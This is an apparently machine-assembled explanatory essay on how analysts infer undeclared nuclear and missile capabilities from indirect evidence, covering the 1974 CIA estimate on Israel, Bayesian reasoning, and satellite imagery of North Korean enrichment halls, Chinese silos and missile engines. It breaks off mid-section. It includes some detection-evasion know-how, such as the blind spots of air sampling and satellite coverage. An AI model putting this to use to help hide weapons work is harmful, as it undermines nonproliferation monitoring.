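# Inferring undeclared weapons capabilities: indirect evidence and the standards for claiming presence or absence

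## What counts as evidence of a weapon that no state has declared?

An undeclared capability is a weapon, or the means to make or use one, that its owner has not acknowledged to the people who are entitled to know about it or are trying to find out. Those people include foreign intelligence services, international inspectors and private researchers with satellite photographs. They seldom see the weapon itself, so they have to decide how much they can claim from indirect evidence such as purchases, buildings, waste heat, chemical residues and missile designs.

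A well-documented case dates from August 1974, when US intelligence agencies finished a top-secret review of which countries might develop nuclear weapons next. India had exploded its first nuclear device three months earlier. The review, the CIA's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), is a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement that the Director of Central Intelligence issues for several agencies. The agencies wrote, "We believe that Israel already has produced nuclear weapons," although Israeli officials had repeatedly assured Washington that their country would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

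The summary, which the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* reprints, gives three grounds. Israel had acquired large quantities of uranium, partly by clandestine means. It was doing ambiguous work on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 (to a few percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for a good bomb). It had also spent heavily on a missile designed to carry nuclear warheads. All of this evidence was indirect, and nobody claimed to have seen a weapon.

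The body of the estimate adds a fourth ground, that Israel had probably obtained some weapons-grade uranium years earlier and would only have had to shape it into bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission's representative objected in a footnote that he had no information to support this, though he accepted the overall judgement. The drafters conceded that the case "cannot be proven beyond a shadow of a doubt".

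The public learned of all this in January 1978, when the CIA released a redacted version of the summary and then called the release a mistake (Burr and Richelson, 2008, *In 1974 Estimate, CIA Found that Israel Already Had a Nuclear Stockpile*). Fuller versions followed in 2008 and 2017. Several paragraphs on Israel are blank even in the 2017 text, so the agencies may have had evidence beyond the grounds they list.

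### Material, device, force, intention

"Having the bomb" can mean four different things, and people often confuse them. A state may have the material, which is enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon. It may have a working device. It may have a deployable force, with weapons small and rugged enough to carry and aircraft or missiles that can reach the target. Or it may intend to build or use such weapons. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next, and the 1974 estimate describes many countries that had one but lacked another.

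Canada's power reactors could have produced enough plutonium for a few hundred fission weapons a year, but Canada had no operating plant to separate it from the spent fuel. The agencies also rated Canada the least likely of the near-nuclear countries to want a bomb. India had exploded a device, but the agencies thought it might not have decided whether to make weapons. Its only bombers, slow Canberras, had a combat radius of about 1,000 nautical miles, and the important Chinese cities were at least 1,400 nautical miles away. Japan could have tested a device within two or three years if it broke its inspection agreements, but it would have needed a decade or more to build a credible independent force.

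Intention is the hardest of the four to observe. The agencies agreed on a description of Japan's reactors and laboratories but disagreed about whether it would seek a weapon, which more photographs of reactors would not have settled. Most expected no weapons programme without a major adverse shift among the great powers. The intelligence chiefs of the Air Force and Navy saw a strong chance that Japan's leaders would decide they needed the bomb, perhaps in the early 1980s.

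Sorted this way, the Israeli evidence looks more uneven than the summary suggests. Uranium concentrate is a raw material and cannot explode. Enrichment research is a possible route to weapons material. Only the Jericho missile bears on a finished weapon, and the agencies relied on it heavily, calling the investment in it "compelling substantiation". They based this on the missile's accuracy. At its full range of about 260 nautical miles, half of all Jerichos would land more than half a nautical mile from the aim point, and the whole re-entry vehicle weighed only about 2,200 pounds. With conventional explosive, such an expensive missile would usually fail to damage its target, so a government that pays for it anyway presumably has a nuclear warhead to put on it.

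It is reasonable to infer a nuclear device from the missile force that would carry it, but a state can order missiles before it has warheads. The French designers had also built Jericho to carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

### Traces and what else could explain them

The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study of how far outsiders can check nuclear stockpiles, distinguishes direct evidence from circumstantial, or indirect, evidence. Direct evidence is the discovery of an undeclared weapon or its nuclear material. Indirect evidence is anything from which an observer infers that a weapon probably exists, such as inconsistent production records. All the published evidence from the 1974 Israeli file is indirect.

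Much indirect evidence consists of signatures, the observable features that an activity usually produces. Some are very hard to suppress. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten first-generation weapons a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. Dissolving spent fuel to extract the plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that operators can trap only by extreme measures. By contrast, a centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for the same number of weapons needs only roughly 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, about what many large commercial buildings use. The CIA wrote in its 1974 estimate that gas centrifuge facilities "have no unique characteristics".

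The other problem with traces is that many are dual-use, meaning that the same equipment or activity also has a civilian or conventional purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the US Congress, stresses that how feasible it is to control such items depends on how widely people use them for other things. In the nuclear case, according to the 1974 estimate, a government could justify every essential facility except the weapons fabrication plant as part of a power programme, and that plant need cost no more than a few million dollars.

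Observers can report a weapon that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). US intelligence came close to a false negative with Israel. A 1963 estimate correctly expected Israel to try for a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it, but analysts moved away from that view a year later. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* compares the 1964 estimate with later historical research, which found that Prime Minister Ben-Gurion had made the basic decisions by 1962 and that Israel began building its arsenal in 1967. According to that research, the 1974 judgement was correct but came seven years after Israel began building the arsenal.

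The National Research Council judged the general record more favourably, finding that in every known case the United States noticed a foreign weapons effort relatively early and well before the first device. That finding leaves out any programme that nobody ever noticed, although later admissions by states such as South Africa provide a partial check.

### How far one clue should move an estimate

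Suppose, then, that a dual-use trace turns up. How much should it change anyone's mind? Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described trials at the CIA, in which he took part as an analyst, of a rule for answering this. The rule needs two inputs. The prior probability is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the new evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. With the prior written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

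revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Analysts might think a country has a 10 percent chance of running a secret weapons programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. If they then learn that it has been buying uranium covertly, and judge this four times as likely with a programme as without one, the odds rise to 4 to 9. The probability is then 4/(4 + 9), or about 31 percent.

If 10 out of 100 countries have a weapons programme, and a clue appears in 80 percent of those 10 and 20 percent of the other 90, then it appears in 8 countries with a programme and 18 without. A country that shows the clue therefore has an 8 in 26, or 31 percent, chance of having a programme, which is lower than many people expect. The clue makes a programme more likely, but most countries that show it still don't have one, because countries without programmes far outnumber those with them.

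The conclusion therefore depends on the prior as much as on the clue. A clue that is four times likelier with the programme than without it raises the probability from 50 percent to 80 percent, but from 1 percent to only about 4 percent. A single clue would have to be 81 times likelier with the programme to raise the probability from 10 percent to 90 percent. When analysts have several clues, they repeat the multiplication for each one, provided that the clues do not depend on one another.

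People tend to neglect the bottom half of the ratio, which is how often the trace would appear without a weapons program. The agencies of 1974 did consider it. Japan, like Israel, was doing intensive centrifuge research, but it had seven power reactors running and many more planned, so the research was to be expected and the ratio is close to one. The same research was a much stronger clue in Israel, which had no power reactor and hence no known domestic use for enriched uranium outside weapons.

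The answer also depends on which alternatives count as the hypothesis being "false". Zlotnick gives the example of a large power that moves troops towards a small neighbour's border. The movement is strong evidence of an invasion if the alternative is that nothing unusual is going on. But if the alternative is that the large power is applying heavy pressure and will stop short of invading, the likelihood ratio falls to about one and the movement hardly favours invasion, because the power would move troops in either case.

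The same document suggests a rival explanation for the Israeli case, which is that a state may only be keeping a weapons option open. The agencies concluded that Taiwan was developing facilities for that purpose and was at least five years from a device. It had a research reactor like the one that supplied India's test, and it had kept trying to buy a plant for separating plutonium. A state keeping its options open will also collect uranium and study enrichment, so those two clues distinguish Israel quite well from a country with no weapons ambitions but rather poorly from one like Taiwan. The Jericho missile is better evidence of the difference, since the agencies saw no sign that Taiwan was making progress on a nuclear delivery system that could threaten the mainland. This is probably the best defence of the weight they gave the missile.

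The agencies published no numbers, so analysts have to choose these ratios themselves, and two analysts would choose different ones. Zlotnick replies that analysts who work in words disagree just as much but hide it. He also raises a more awkward problem, which is that an analyst's prior affects how he judges the evidence. In 1962 Cuban refugees reported objects near Havana that looked like medium-range missiles. An analyst who doubted the reports may well have done so because he already thought Moscow would never be so foolish, in which case he counted his prior twice. People also tend to revise their odds too cautiously. Zlotnick's earlier article, *Theorem for Prediction*, describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students moved their odds in the right direction as evidence came in, but less far than the rule justified.

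### Why absence is harder to claim than presence

A claim of presence states that a capability or site exists, or that an event occurred. One verified find can establish it, no matter how many other buildings the inspectors never entered. The National Research Council points out that if a state has promised to declare all its weapons, a single undeclared weapon or container of nuclear material is a violation unless the state promptly and satisfactorily explains it. Verification matters because the state may reply that it had only just moved the container and had not updated its list. The Council therefore favoured tagging every declared item, so that inspectors could recognize an untagged one as undeclared. A find establishes only the presence of what was found. A container of plutonium proves that the material exists, but does not show that the state has a nuclear device or a nuclear force,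 or what it intends.

A claim that something does not exist or did not happen is stronger than a report that nobody found it, and no single observation can establish absence. The agencies made this distinction when assessing whether Israel had the plant it would have needed to separate plutonium at its Dimona reactor site. They wrote that they had no conclusive evidence of the plant's "presence or absence", and that Israel could have installed a small one, for instance inside a laboratory that handled radioactive material, with little chance of detection. A failed search is only weak evidence of absence when it would probably have missed the thing anyway.

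Even a very good search leaves some uncertainty. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, access to its production records, sites and staff. The inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output, and their figure matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, about 5 percent. They concluded that they had no evidence of undeclared weapons or material. But the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a first weapon, so the calculation could not rule out that South Africa had kept enough uranium for one.

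How much evidence a failed search provides depends on what the searchers were looking for. A 1999 IAEA study estimated what 26 air-sampling stations could detect across a million square kilometers of the Middle East, concentrating on the 15 percent of that area with the roads, power lines and towns that a secret plant would need. If a plant were extracting plutonium, the network would have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting one or more of its weekly releases over 85 percent of that ground, or nearly 130,000 square kilometers, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per release. For a centrifuge plant, the stations would have the same chance over only 2 percent of the ground, or about 3,000 square kilometers. A year without detections would therefore barely change the odds of a hidden centrifuge plant, but it would be good reason to doubt that anyone in the covered area was extracting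 plutonium, unless the operators were freezing the krypton out of their releases.

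## What can a photograph show about a hidden weapons site?

Air sampling would miss most centrifuge plants, so outsiders who look for them rely heavily on satellite photographs. These show roofs, fences and whatever stands outdoors, but not the centrifuges. To infer what is inside a building, an analyst first identifies the location and matches its fixed features to other pictures of the same place. The analyst then measures those features, compares pictures from different dates, and considers what other kinds of site would look the same.

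North Korea is a good case for judging these methods. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so for years analysts had little except overhead photographs. Since 2024 its state media have published pictures from inside the enrichment halls, which provide a partial check on the analysts' inferences.

### Finding Kangson

In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that North Korea had a secret enrichment plant, and by the end of June the press had the name US intelligence used for it, Kangson. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) describes how Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies traced the name to a building. Kangson is an old name for Chollima, a steel town near Pyongyang. The team searched the area for large facilities and ruled out any that Kim Jong Il or Kim Jong Un had been shown inspecting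 in North Korean propaganda, which left one hall.

Older photographs show that the site was farmland in 2001 and that the hall was under construction by April 2002. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the hall's roof was bare while snow lay on nearby roofs, so something inside was giving off heat.

A machine shop is also warm in winter, and North Korea builds walls around many factories. The Diplomat nevertheless called the building, which had been found in photographs, an enrichment plant. It relied on an anonymous US government official, who had confirmed that the site was the one intelligence agencies called Kangson. Lewis was more careful, saying his team could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant, only that the building was suitable and had no obvious inconsistencies with that use.

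### Pixels and shadows

The detail in an overhead image depends first on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land almost daily at about 3 meters per pixel. The sharpest commercial images, such as those from the Pléiades Neo satellites, have pixels of about 30 centimeters. A hall 120 meters long and 47 meters wide fills about 40 by 16 pixels in the coarser image and 400 by 157 in the sharper one.

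The coarser images can show which week a roof went on, but a truck in them is only two or three pixels long, too small to identify. At 30 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can tell a truck from a car and count the cooling units along a wall, but might still not know what the truck is for. US analysts had this problem with trucks at Iraqi sites before the 2003 war.

An image taken from straight above doesn't show height directly, but the shadow gives it:

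height = length of shadow × tangent of the sun's elevation

A building's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the sun's elevation, or angle above the horizon, which is fixed by the date, time and latitude. Suppose a hall casts a 17-meter shadow on level ground when the sun is 35 degrees up. The tangent of 35 degrees is 0.70, so the hall is about 12 meters high. *Construction at North Korea’s Kangson Facility* (2024), published by 38 North, a Washington programme that monitors the country, gives the same height for Kangson's main building. An error of one pixel in measuring the shadow changes the calculated height by about 20 centimeters if the pixels are 30 centimeters wide, and by about 2 meters if they are 3 meters wide. If the ground slopes down away from the wall, the shadow is longer and the building seems taller than it is.

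The number of floors is a separate question, since 12 meters could be three ordinary storeys or a single tall hall.

### The dispute over Kangson

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) made the most detailed case against Kangson, based mainly on the hall's floors and headroom. North Korea's centrifuges descend from a Pakistani model, the P-2, which needs about 6 meters of headroom, and the hall looked too tall for that. Its windows suggested an upper storey with a heavy concrete floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms. The article argued that these pads would be too heavy for an upper floor, and that putting centrifuges beneath such a floor would be unusual because an earthquake could bring it down. Kangson also had no visible air-conditioning units like those at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear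 complex, and at Kahuta in Pakistan.

The article also noted that an enrichment plant at full capacity should handle 40 to 60 cylinders a year of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Governments monitoring the site, however, had told a United Nations panel that they had seen no transfers. The article concluded that Kangson was probably a machine shop making centrifuge parts.

This was a serious attempt to find features that would distinguish the two explanations, which heat and walls could not do. But much of it depended on things that nobody had seen, and not seeing something is evidence of its absence only to the extent that the photographs would have shown it. Suppose a site makes 50 cylinder transfers a year, and each leaves a cylinder in the open for one hour of a ten-hour day. Over a year, one clear, sharp image every day would almost certainly catch at least one transfer,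 while one such image a month would have only about a 15 percent chance. If trucks unload indoors, the chance is close to zero however many images are taken, and The Diplomat had already pointed to an opening in the hall that looked large enough for trucks. The article acknowledged that commercial satellites might miss the transfers, but assumed that governments were watching more continuously.

In early 2024 North Korea began extending the building. 38 North judged in March that the extension was probably for storage or offices and would not add enrichment capacity, even if Kangson was an enrichment plant. That September, state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. Lewis compared them with satellite images and found that the odd shape of the annex in the photographs and its unusual columns and beams were a strong match for the new extension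 at Kangson, according to Reuters' *Photos likely show undeclared North Korea uranium enrichment site, analysts say* (2024). 38 North still thought the pictures could be from Yongbyon.

The IAEA agreed with Lewis. In his November 2024 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said the pictures were consistent with both the main building and the annex at Kangson, and called the site an undeclared enrichment facility. One photograph showed workers installing centrifuges in the annex, which 38 North had taken for storage or offices.

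No inspector has been inside, but anyone who argues that the site is a machine shop now has to explain photographs of centrifuges in a room shaped like this one. Photographs taken from the ground were also important evidence in the case of the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

### A second hall at Yongbyon

By December 2024 analysts knew what a North Korean enrichment hall looked like from above, and that month another one began to appear. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), published in June, reports that on 9 December there were holes in a grid pattern on either side of an old building. By late January workers had demolished the old building, which made it clear that the holes were foundations for the pillars of one large structure. The pillars and roof trusses were up by 30 March, the central hall had a roof by 10 April, and the outside of the building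 was complete by 26 May.

The four months before the roof went on were the most informative, because satellites could photograph the floor plan. The building had a large central hall with offices along the sides and ends, as at Kangson. 38 North thought the pillars were probably meant to carry a suspended floor for the centrifuges, which need vibration-free support.

It measured the new building at about 120 by 47 meters and Kangson at 116 by 47. The 4-meter difference means little, because analysts' measurements of Kangson alone differ by that much. The Diplomat had measured Kangson at 110 by 50 meters, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) at 115 by 50. CSIS also said that confirming the new building's purpose would require more information.

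38 North examined the site again in November 2025. Workers had installed six possible heat exchangers along the south-east side since September, and other equipment lay outside, so they were probably still fitting out the interior. Centrifuges need cooling, but so do data centres and many factories, so heat exchangers alone are weak evidence of enrichment. They are stronger evidence here because the building is walled, has Kangson's floor plan and stands inside a nuclear complex, though 38 North still called it only a "possible" enrichment facility.

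On 3 June 2026, state media reported that Kim had visited a new enrichment plant, again without naming the place (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). Five days later, the IAEA said that the interior was "consistent with" the new building at Yongbyon. In its report of 28 August, the agency went further and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment facility. It did so by comparing the June photographs with satellite images from the construction period, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). Without images taken before the roof went on, the agency would have had little to compare the photographs with.

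The June photographs also showed centrifuges on both the upper and lower floors. This weakens one of the main arguments made in 2020, that North Korea would not put centrifuges on an upper floor or underneath one.

### Counting machines through a roof

The IAEA report says that the new building could hold up to 28 cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, had reached similar estimates a year earlier without seeing the interior. They measured the central hall at about 95 by 24 meters. Because North Korea had packed its newer halls more tightly than its older ones, they considered several densities and estimated that the hall would fit 24, 28 or 32 cascades.

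The number of centrifuges is much less certain. Lewis and Lair assumed 164 per cascade, which gives 4,592 centrifuges for 28 cascades and about 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, also counted 28 cascades after the June photographs appeared, but estimated about 9,184 centrifuges and 160 kilograms a year, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. That works out to 328 centrifuges per cascade, twice the number Lewis and Lair assumed. At the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per weapon, the lower estimate is enough for about three weapons a year and the higher for about six.

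38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert's count of some 4,600 centrifuges and another's range of 100 to 200 kilograms, and adds that some of the capacity could go to reactor fuel instead. Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA said it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade has, how well they perform or how much they run.

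A centrifuge's performance is hard to judge even from a close-up photograph. When the first pictures from inside a North Korean enrichment plant came out, 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) described the machines as a more advanced design than those an American delegation had seen in 2010. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) found that their outside dimensions fitted the older type, though the internal parts could still have improved. The Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Facilities* says the images do not allow a quantitative check of North Korea's claim to have better centrifuges.

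The interior photographs still greatly narrowed one estimate of how much highly enriched uranium North Korea could have made. In 2023, VERTIC put the total by the end of that year at between 0.28 and 2.1 tonnes. The photographs allowed it to discard many of its scenarios, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes.

Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) specifies that this extension is part of the older Yongbyon plant, not the new hall. It is probably meant for more centrifuges, since the other extensions turned out to hold them, but nobody has published a picture of the inside.

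### Tunnels and chambers

An analyst can learn even less from photographs of a tunnel than from photographs of a building, because a building's floor plan is visible until the roof goes on. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Iran's Natanz enrichment site in 2020, Iran said it would build a replacement in the mountains nearby. Construction followed at Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz. Satellites can photograph the entrances, the roads and the heaps of excavated rock there.

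Analysts can roughly estimate the space inside from the size of those heaps. Broken rock takes up perhaps one and a half times its original volume, so a heap of 150,000 cubic meters would mean workers had dug out about 100,000. The excavated volume limits how much could fit in the mountain but does not show what is there. A 2026 CSIS study dated the construction at Pickaxe Mountain but could not confirm that Iran had moved centrifuges in.

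The excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea shows why guessing calls for care. In 1998 US intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility there, but American inspectors who visited in May 1999 found an unfinished, mostly empty set of tunnels that was not suited to a reactor.

Sometimes a satellite photographs the important object, but its purpose is still unclear. At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, images from late 2025 showed what looked like a cylindrical chamber inside a building under construction. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it was about 36 meters long and 12 meters across, and suggested it might be a vessel for containing large explosions. Nuclear weapons designers need such vessels to test how explosives compress a metal core, but engineers also use them to develop conventional weapons.

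A sharper photograph would improve the measurements but would not settle the purpose, since a large steel cylinder is consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing between them would require a different kind of evidence, such as uranium particles in the dust or the instruments attached to the chamber.

### Silos or wind turbines

In the summer of 2021 Lewis and his colleague Decker Eveleth found about 120 identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen in western China and concluded that they were silos for intercontinental missiles. Some readers, including Chinese commentators, replied that the sites were foundations for a wind farm. That was reasonable, because that part of Gansu province has some of the largest wind farms in the world. Without other evidence, a grid of holes in the desert there was more likely to be for turbines than for missiles.

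The details suggested that the sites were not for wind turbines. They were about 3 kilometers apart, much farther than turbines usually are. Inflatable domes covered many of the excavations, which a company building turbines would have no obvious reason to hide. China had used similar domes at a missile training area in Inner Mongolia where it was building silos.

Later construction showed that Yumen was a missile silo field, because round silo lids appeared there instead of the towers and blades that a wind farm would soon have had. Researchers found two more fields that summer, and by 2023 the US Defense Department was counting at least 300 new silos across the three. A photograph of a closed lid cannot show whether the silo has a missile in it. In December 2025 the department judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos.

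### Hidden, staged and invented scenes

So far the owners of these sites have mostly built roofs because buildings need them, but owners who know satellites are overhead can also build one to block the view. In the months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran put roofs over wrecked buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. At Parchin it used concrete to cover the building containing the chamber, and by February 2026 overhead images no longer showed the structure. A new roof over a wrecked building suggests that someone wants to work underneath, but the work could be salvage, repair or clearing rubble.

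Decoys can make a photograph appear to show weapons that aren't there. In 2023, satellite images of Russia's Engels air base showed the outline of a bomber painted on the tarmac. Analysts can detect this trick with the shadows they use to measure a building's height, because a painted bomber casts none. Full-size models, such as the wooden rocket launchers Ukraine has used, do cast shadows, so analysts need other evidence to tell them from real weapons, such as engine heat or a record of the vehicle moving.

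Shadows can also expose staged footage. In March 2022, North Korea announced that it had launched its largest missile, the Hwasong-17, and released a film of Kim watching. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile was the older Hwasong-15. The shadows in the film suggested that it was shot in the morning, but the launch took place in the afternoon, and the weather didn't match either. The ministry thought that at least part of the footage came from an earlier launch that had failed.

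Image generators have made it easy to invent a scene. During the fighting of June 2025, people shared a picture of an Israeli F-35 fighter supposedly shot down in the Iranian desert. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, pointed out that the bystanders were as big as the nearby vehicles and that the sand showed no mark of an impact. Errors like these will get rarer as the generators improve, so it is safer to check where an image came from. For a satellite picture, an analyst can ask the imaging company for the original file or look for another satellite's image of the same place on the same day.

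Outsiders have no second source for a photograph taken inside a closed building. The pictures of Kim at Kangson and Yongbyon all came from a government that wants the world to believe in its arsenal. Their columns and layout match structures that satellites had photographed before the roofs went on, which is good evidence that the rooms are where analysts say they are. The pictures are weaker evidence about the machines, because a row of empty casings would look the same. The IAEA still has to look outside for signs that a plant is running. *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), a news summary of the August report, mentions one such sign at the new Yongbyon hall, where part of the cooling system was apparently operating early that year.

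## What do a familiar design and a reported transfer prove?

Missiles are easier to study from pictures than centrifuges are, because governments parade them and film them in flight. An analyst can often estimate a missile's size, weight and thrust, and may notice that a part looks like one from another country. A design can spread in several ways, so the resemblance does not prove that the other country supplied the part. A state that has the design, or even the hardware, may still be unable to make a working weapon.

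### Measuring a missile from pictures

An analyst can measure a missile in a photograph against an object of known size, such as a truck whose maker publishes its dimensions. If the truck is 20 meters long and fills 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 2 centimeters, so a missile on its back that is 90 pixels wide is about 1.8 meters across. But an analyst can infer little about the missile from the truck's capacity. In 2012 North Korea paraded a new missile on an unusually large truck, and many people took it for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile with a range over 5,500 kilometers. Wright (2012), in *North Korea's New Missile*, summed up their reasoning as "big truck = big missile" and argued that the missile was too small to be an ICBM.

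An analyst who knows one dimension can calculate the others from proportions, and wreckage sometimes makes it possible to check the result. In January 2024 a missile hit Kharkiv in Ukraine, and three UN sanctions investigators later measured the wreckage. Two of them and an independent expert on North Korean (DPRK) weapons describe the work in the field report *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026). The base of the engine was about 110 centimeters wide. In a North Korean photograph of a Hwasong-11B in flight, the front end of the engine is about 83 percent as wide as the base, which gives 91.2 centimeters. The investigators had measured 92 centimeters on the wreck. An earlier published estimate of the missile's diameter at that point was about 85 centimeters.

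The engine is harder to judge from outside, because the missile's body hides it until launch. After North Korea tested its Nodong missile in 1993, many analysts assumed that it used a cluster of four engines from the Scud, an older Soviet missile. When the Nodong turned up in Iran and Pakistan in 1998, film showed a single, larger engine. When the Hwasong-12 first appeared on parade in April 2017, most experts wondered whether it was a variant of a missile they already knew. Its flight a month later showed that it was a new missile with a new engine, according to *North Korea's Hwasong-12 Missile*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group. Analysts could see one main nozzle with four small steering engines around it.

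Film of a launch also allows an estimate of thrust. The engine has to hold up the missile's weight and accelerate it as well:

thrust = mass × (acceleration + 9.81 m/s²)

In *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, published in August 2017, Elleman used the Hwasong-12's dimensions to estimate its mass at 24,000 to 25,000 kilograms and the launch video to estimate its acceleration at 8.5 to 9.0 meters per second squared. Adding gravitational acceleration and using the middle values gives a total thrust of 24,500 × (8.75 + 9.81), or about 455,000 newtons, which is 46 tonnes. The steering engines supply about 6 tonnes, leaving 40 for the main engine. The same calculation for the larger Hwasong-14, at about 33,500 kilograms and 4.25 meters per second squared, gives a total thrust of 48 tonnes, so the two missiles could well have the same engine.

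These figures are less precise than they look. Volume grows with the cube of length, so a 3 percent error in the scale changes the estimated mass by about 9 percent and the thrust by about 4 tonnes. Small timing errors also affect the result. A 17-meter missile that rises by its own length in 2.0 seconds accelerates at 8.5 meters per second squared. If it takes 2.1 seconds, the acceleration is 7.7 and the thrust is 2 tonnes lower. Elleman also had to assume that North Korea had not altered the video. US intelligence nevertheless arrived at a similar figure of 48 tons, according to The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017).

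### Missiles made for a parade

The object in the picture may also be a dummy. In April 2012, North Korea paraded six missiles on large trucks, which started an argument about whether the missiles, called the KN-08 by the US military, were real. The German engineers Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker studied close-up photographs and concluded that all six were mock-ups. They said there was "still no evidence that North Korea actually has a functional ICBM" (Space Daily, *N. Korea missiles at parade were mock-ups*) and suggested that the country might not be making serious progress towards one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *N. Korea's new missiles are fakes*, 2012).

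Most specialists accepted that the missiles were mock-ups but disagreed about what this implied. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) suggested that they might be "real fakes", models of a missile North Korea was actually developing. Armies have little reason to drive real missiles through a city, and any development programme produces many models, as 38 North's *A New ICBM for North Korea?* (2015) pointed out. A mock-up on parade is therefore about as likely with a real programme as with a bluff, and should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the programme is real.

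The changes between parades were better evidence. The models paraded in July 2013 had securely riveted access panels, with rivet patterns that matched wreckage of the Unha-3, a rocket North Korea had flown. 38 North's *Real Fake Missiles* (2013) took this as consistent with a genuine programme, but Schiller and Schmucker still thought the design technically absurd. In a later paper with a third author, they accepted that there was no proof either way (Asan Institute's *Assessment of North Korea's Latest ICBM Mock-Up*).

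The ICBM that North Korea launched in July 2017 was the Hwasong-14. The KN-08 had still not flown by 2019, so the launch did not clearly prove the sceptics wrong. Schiller notes that the two missiles have almost the same outside dimensions, so the KN-08 parade models did give some idea of what was coming. The engine was different, though. If North Korea obtained it from abroad in about 2016, its ICBM work in 2012 may really have been going badly.

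### Why two missiles look alike

The simplest explanation for a resemblance is a purchase. Schiller (2019) reports in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* that the Nodong Iran displayed in 1998 had Cyrillic lettering. A buyer of finished missiles does not need a development programme, so the failed tests expected from such a programme also tend to be missing.

A second possibility is that the original designer hands over the drawings and helps another factory start production. The Soviet bureau that designed the RD-250 engine did this in 1965 for a plant in Ukraine. Such a transfer leaves evidence in the form of documents, visits by engineers and a production line.

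States also copy weapons without permission. North Korea acquired two Soviet-made Scuds from Egypt in the early 1980s to take apart and reproduce, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*. Copied parts would probably differ from the originals in materials, welds or tolerances, and early copies would probably fail often.

Engineers can bring a design to another country from memory. About ten specialists from the Makeyev bureau, which developed the Scud and the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile, visited North Korea in 1992. Russian authorities stopped about 60 more from flying out that autumn. Engineers who move abroad tend to reuse their old solutions, so an analyst would expect familiar methods in parts with new dimensions. Travel records and interviews are the best evidence that engineers brought the design.

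Lastly, two teams may independently arrive at the same design because physics limits their options. Every liquid-fuel engine of this type has a pump that forces fuel and oxidizer into a combustion chamber and a nozzle that directs the exhaust. Engines with the same propellants and similar thrust will have chambers and nozzles of similar size, whoever builds them.

For this reason, a match in something the designer could easily have done differently is much stronger evidence than a match in overall shape. Schiller gives an example from the Nodong. A Russian textbook for a missile-production course in Iran in the 1990s contained a drawing of a fixture for making rocket engines, and the diameter of the nozzle's throat, its narrowest part, was exactly that of the Nodong's engine. Physical constraints are unlikely to explain the match, since many other diameters would have worked. It suggests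 a common Soviet design but does not show who built North Korea's engines.

### Where did the Hwasong engine come from?

The RD-250 dispute depends on the difference between the origin of a design and the origin of the hardware. Soviet engineers developed the RD-250 in the 1960s for the R-36 ICBM. It normally has two combustion chambers, which share one turbopump and together produce about 80 tonnes of thrust. One chamber alone would therefore produce about 40 tonnes, the figure Elleman calculated for the Hwasong-12's main engine.

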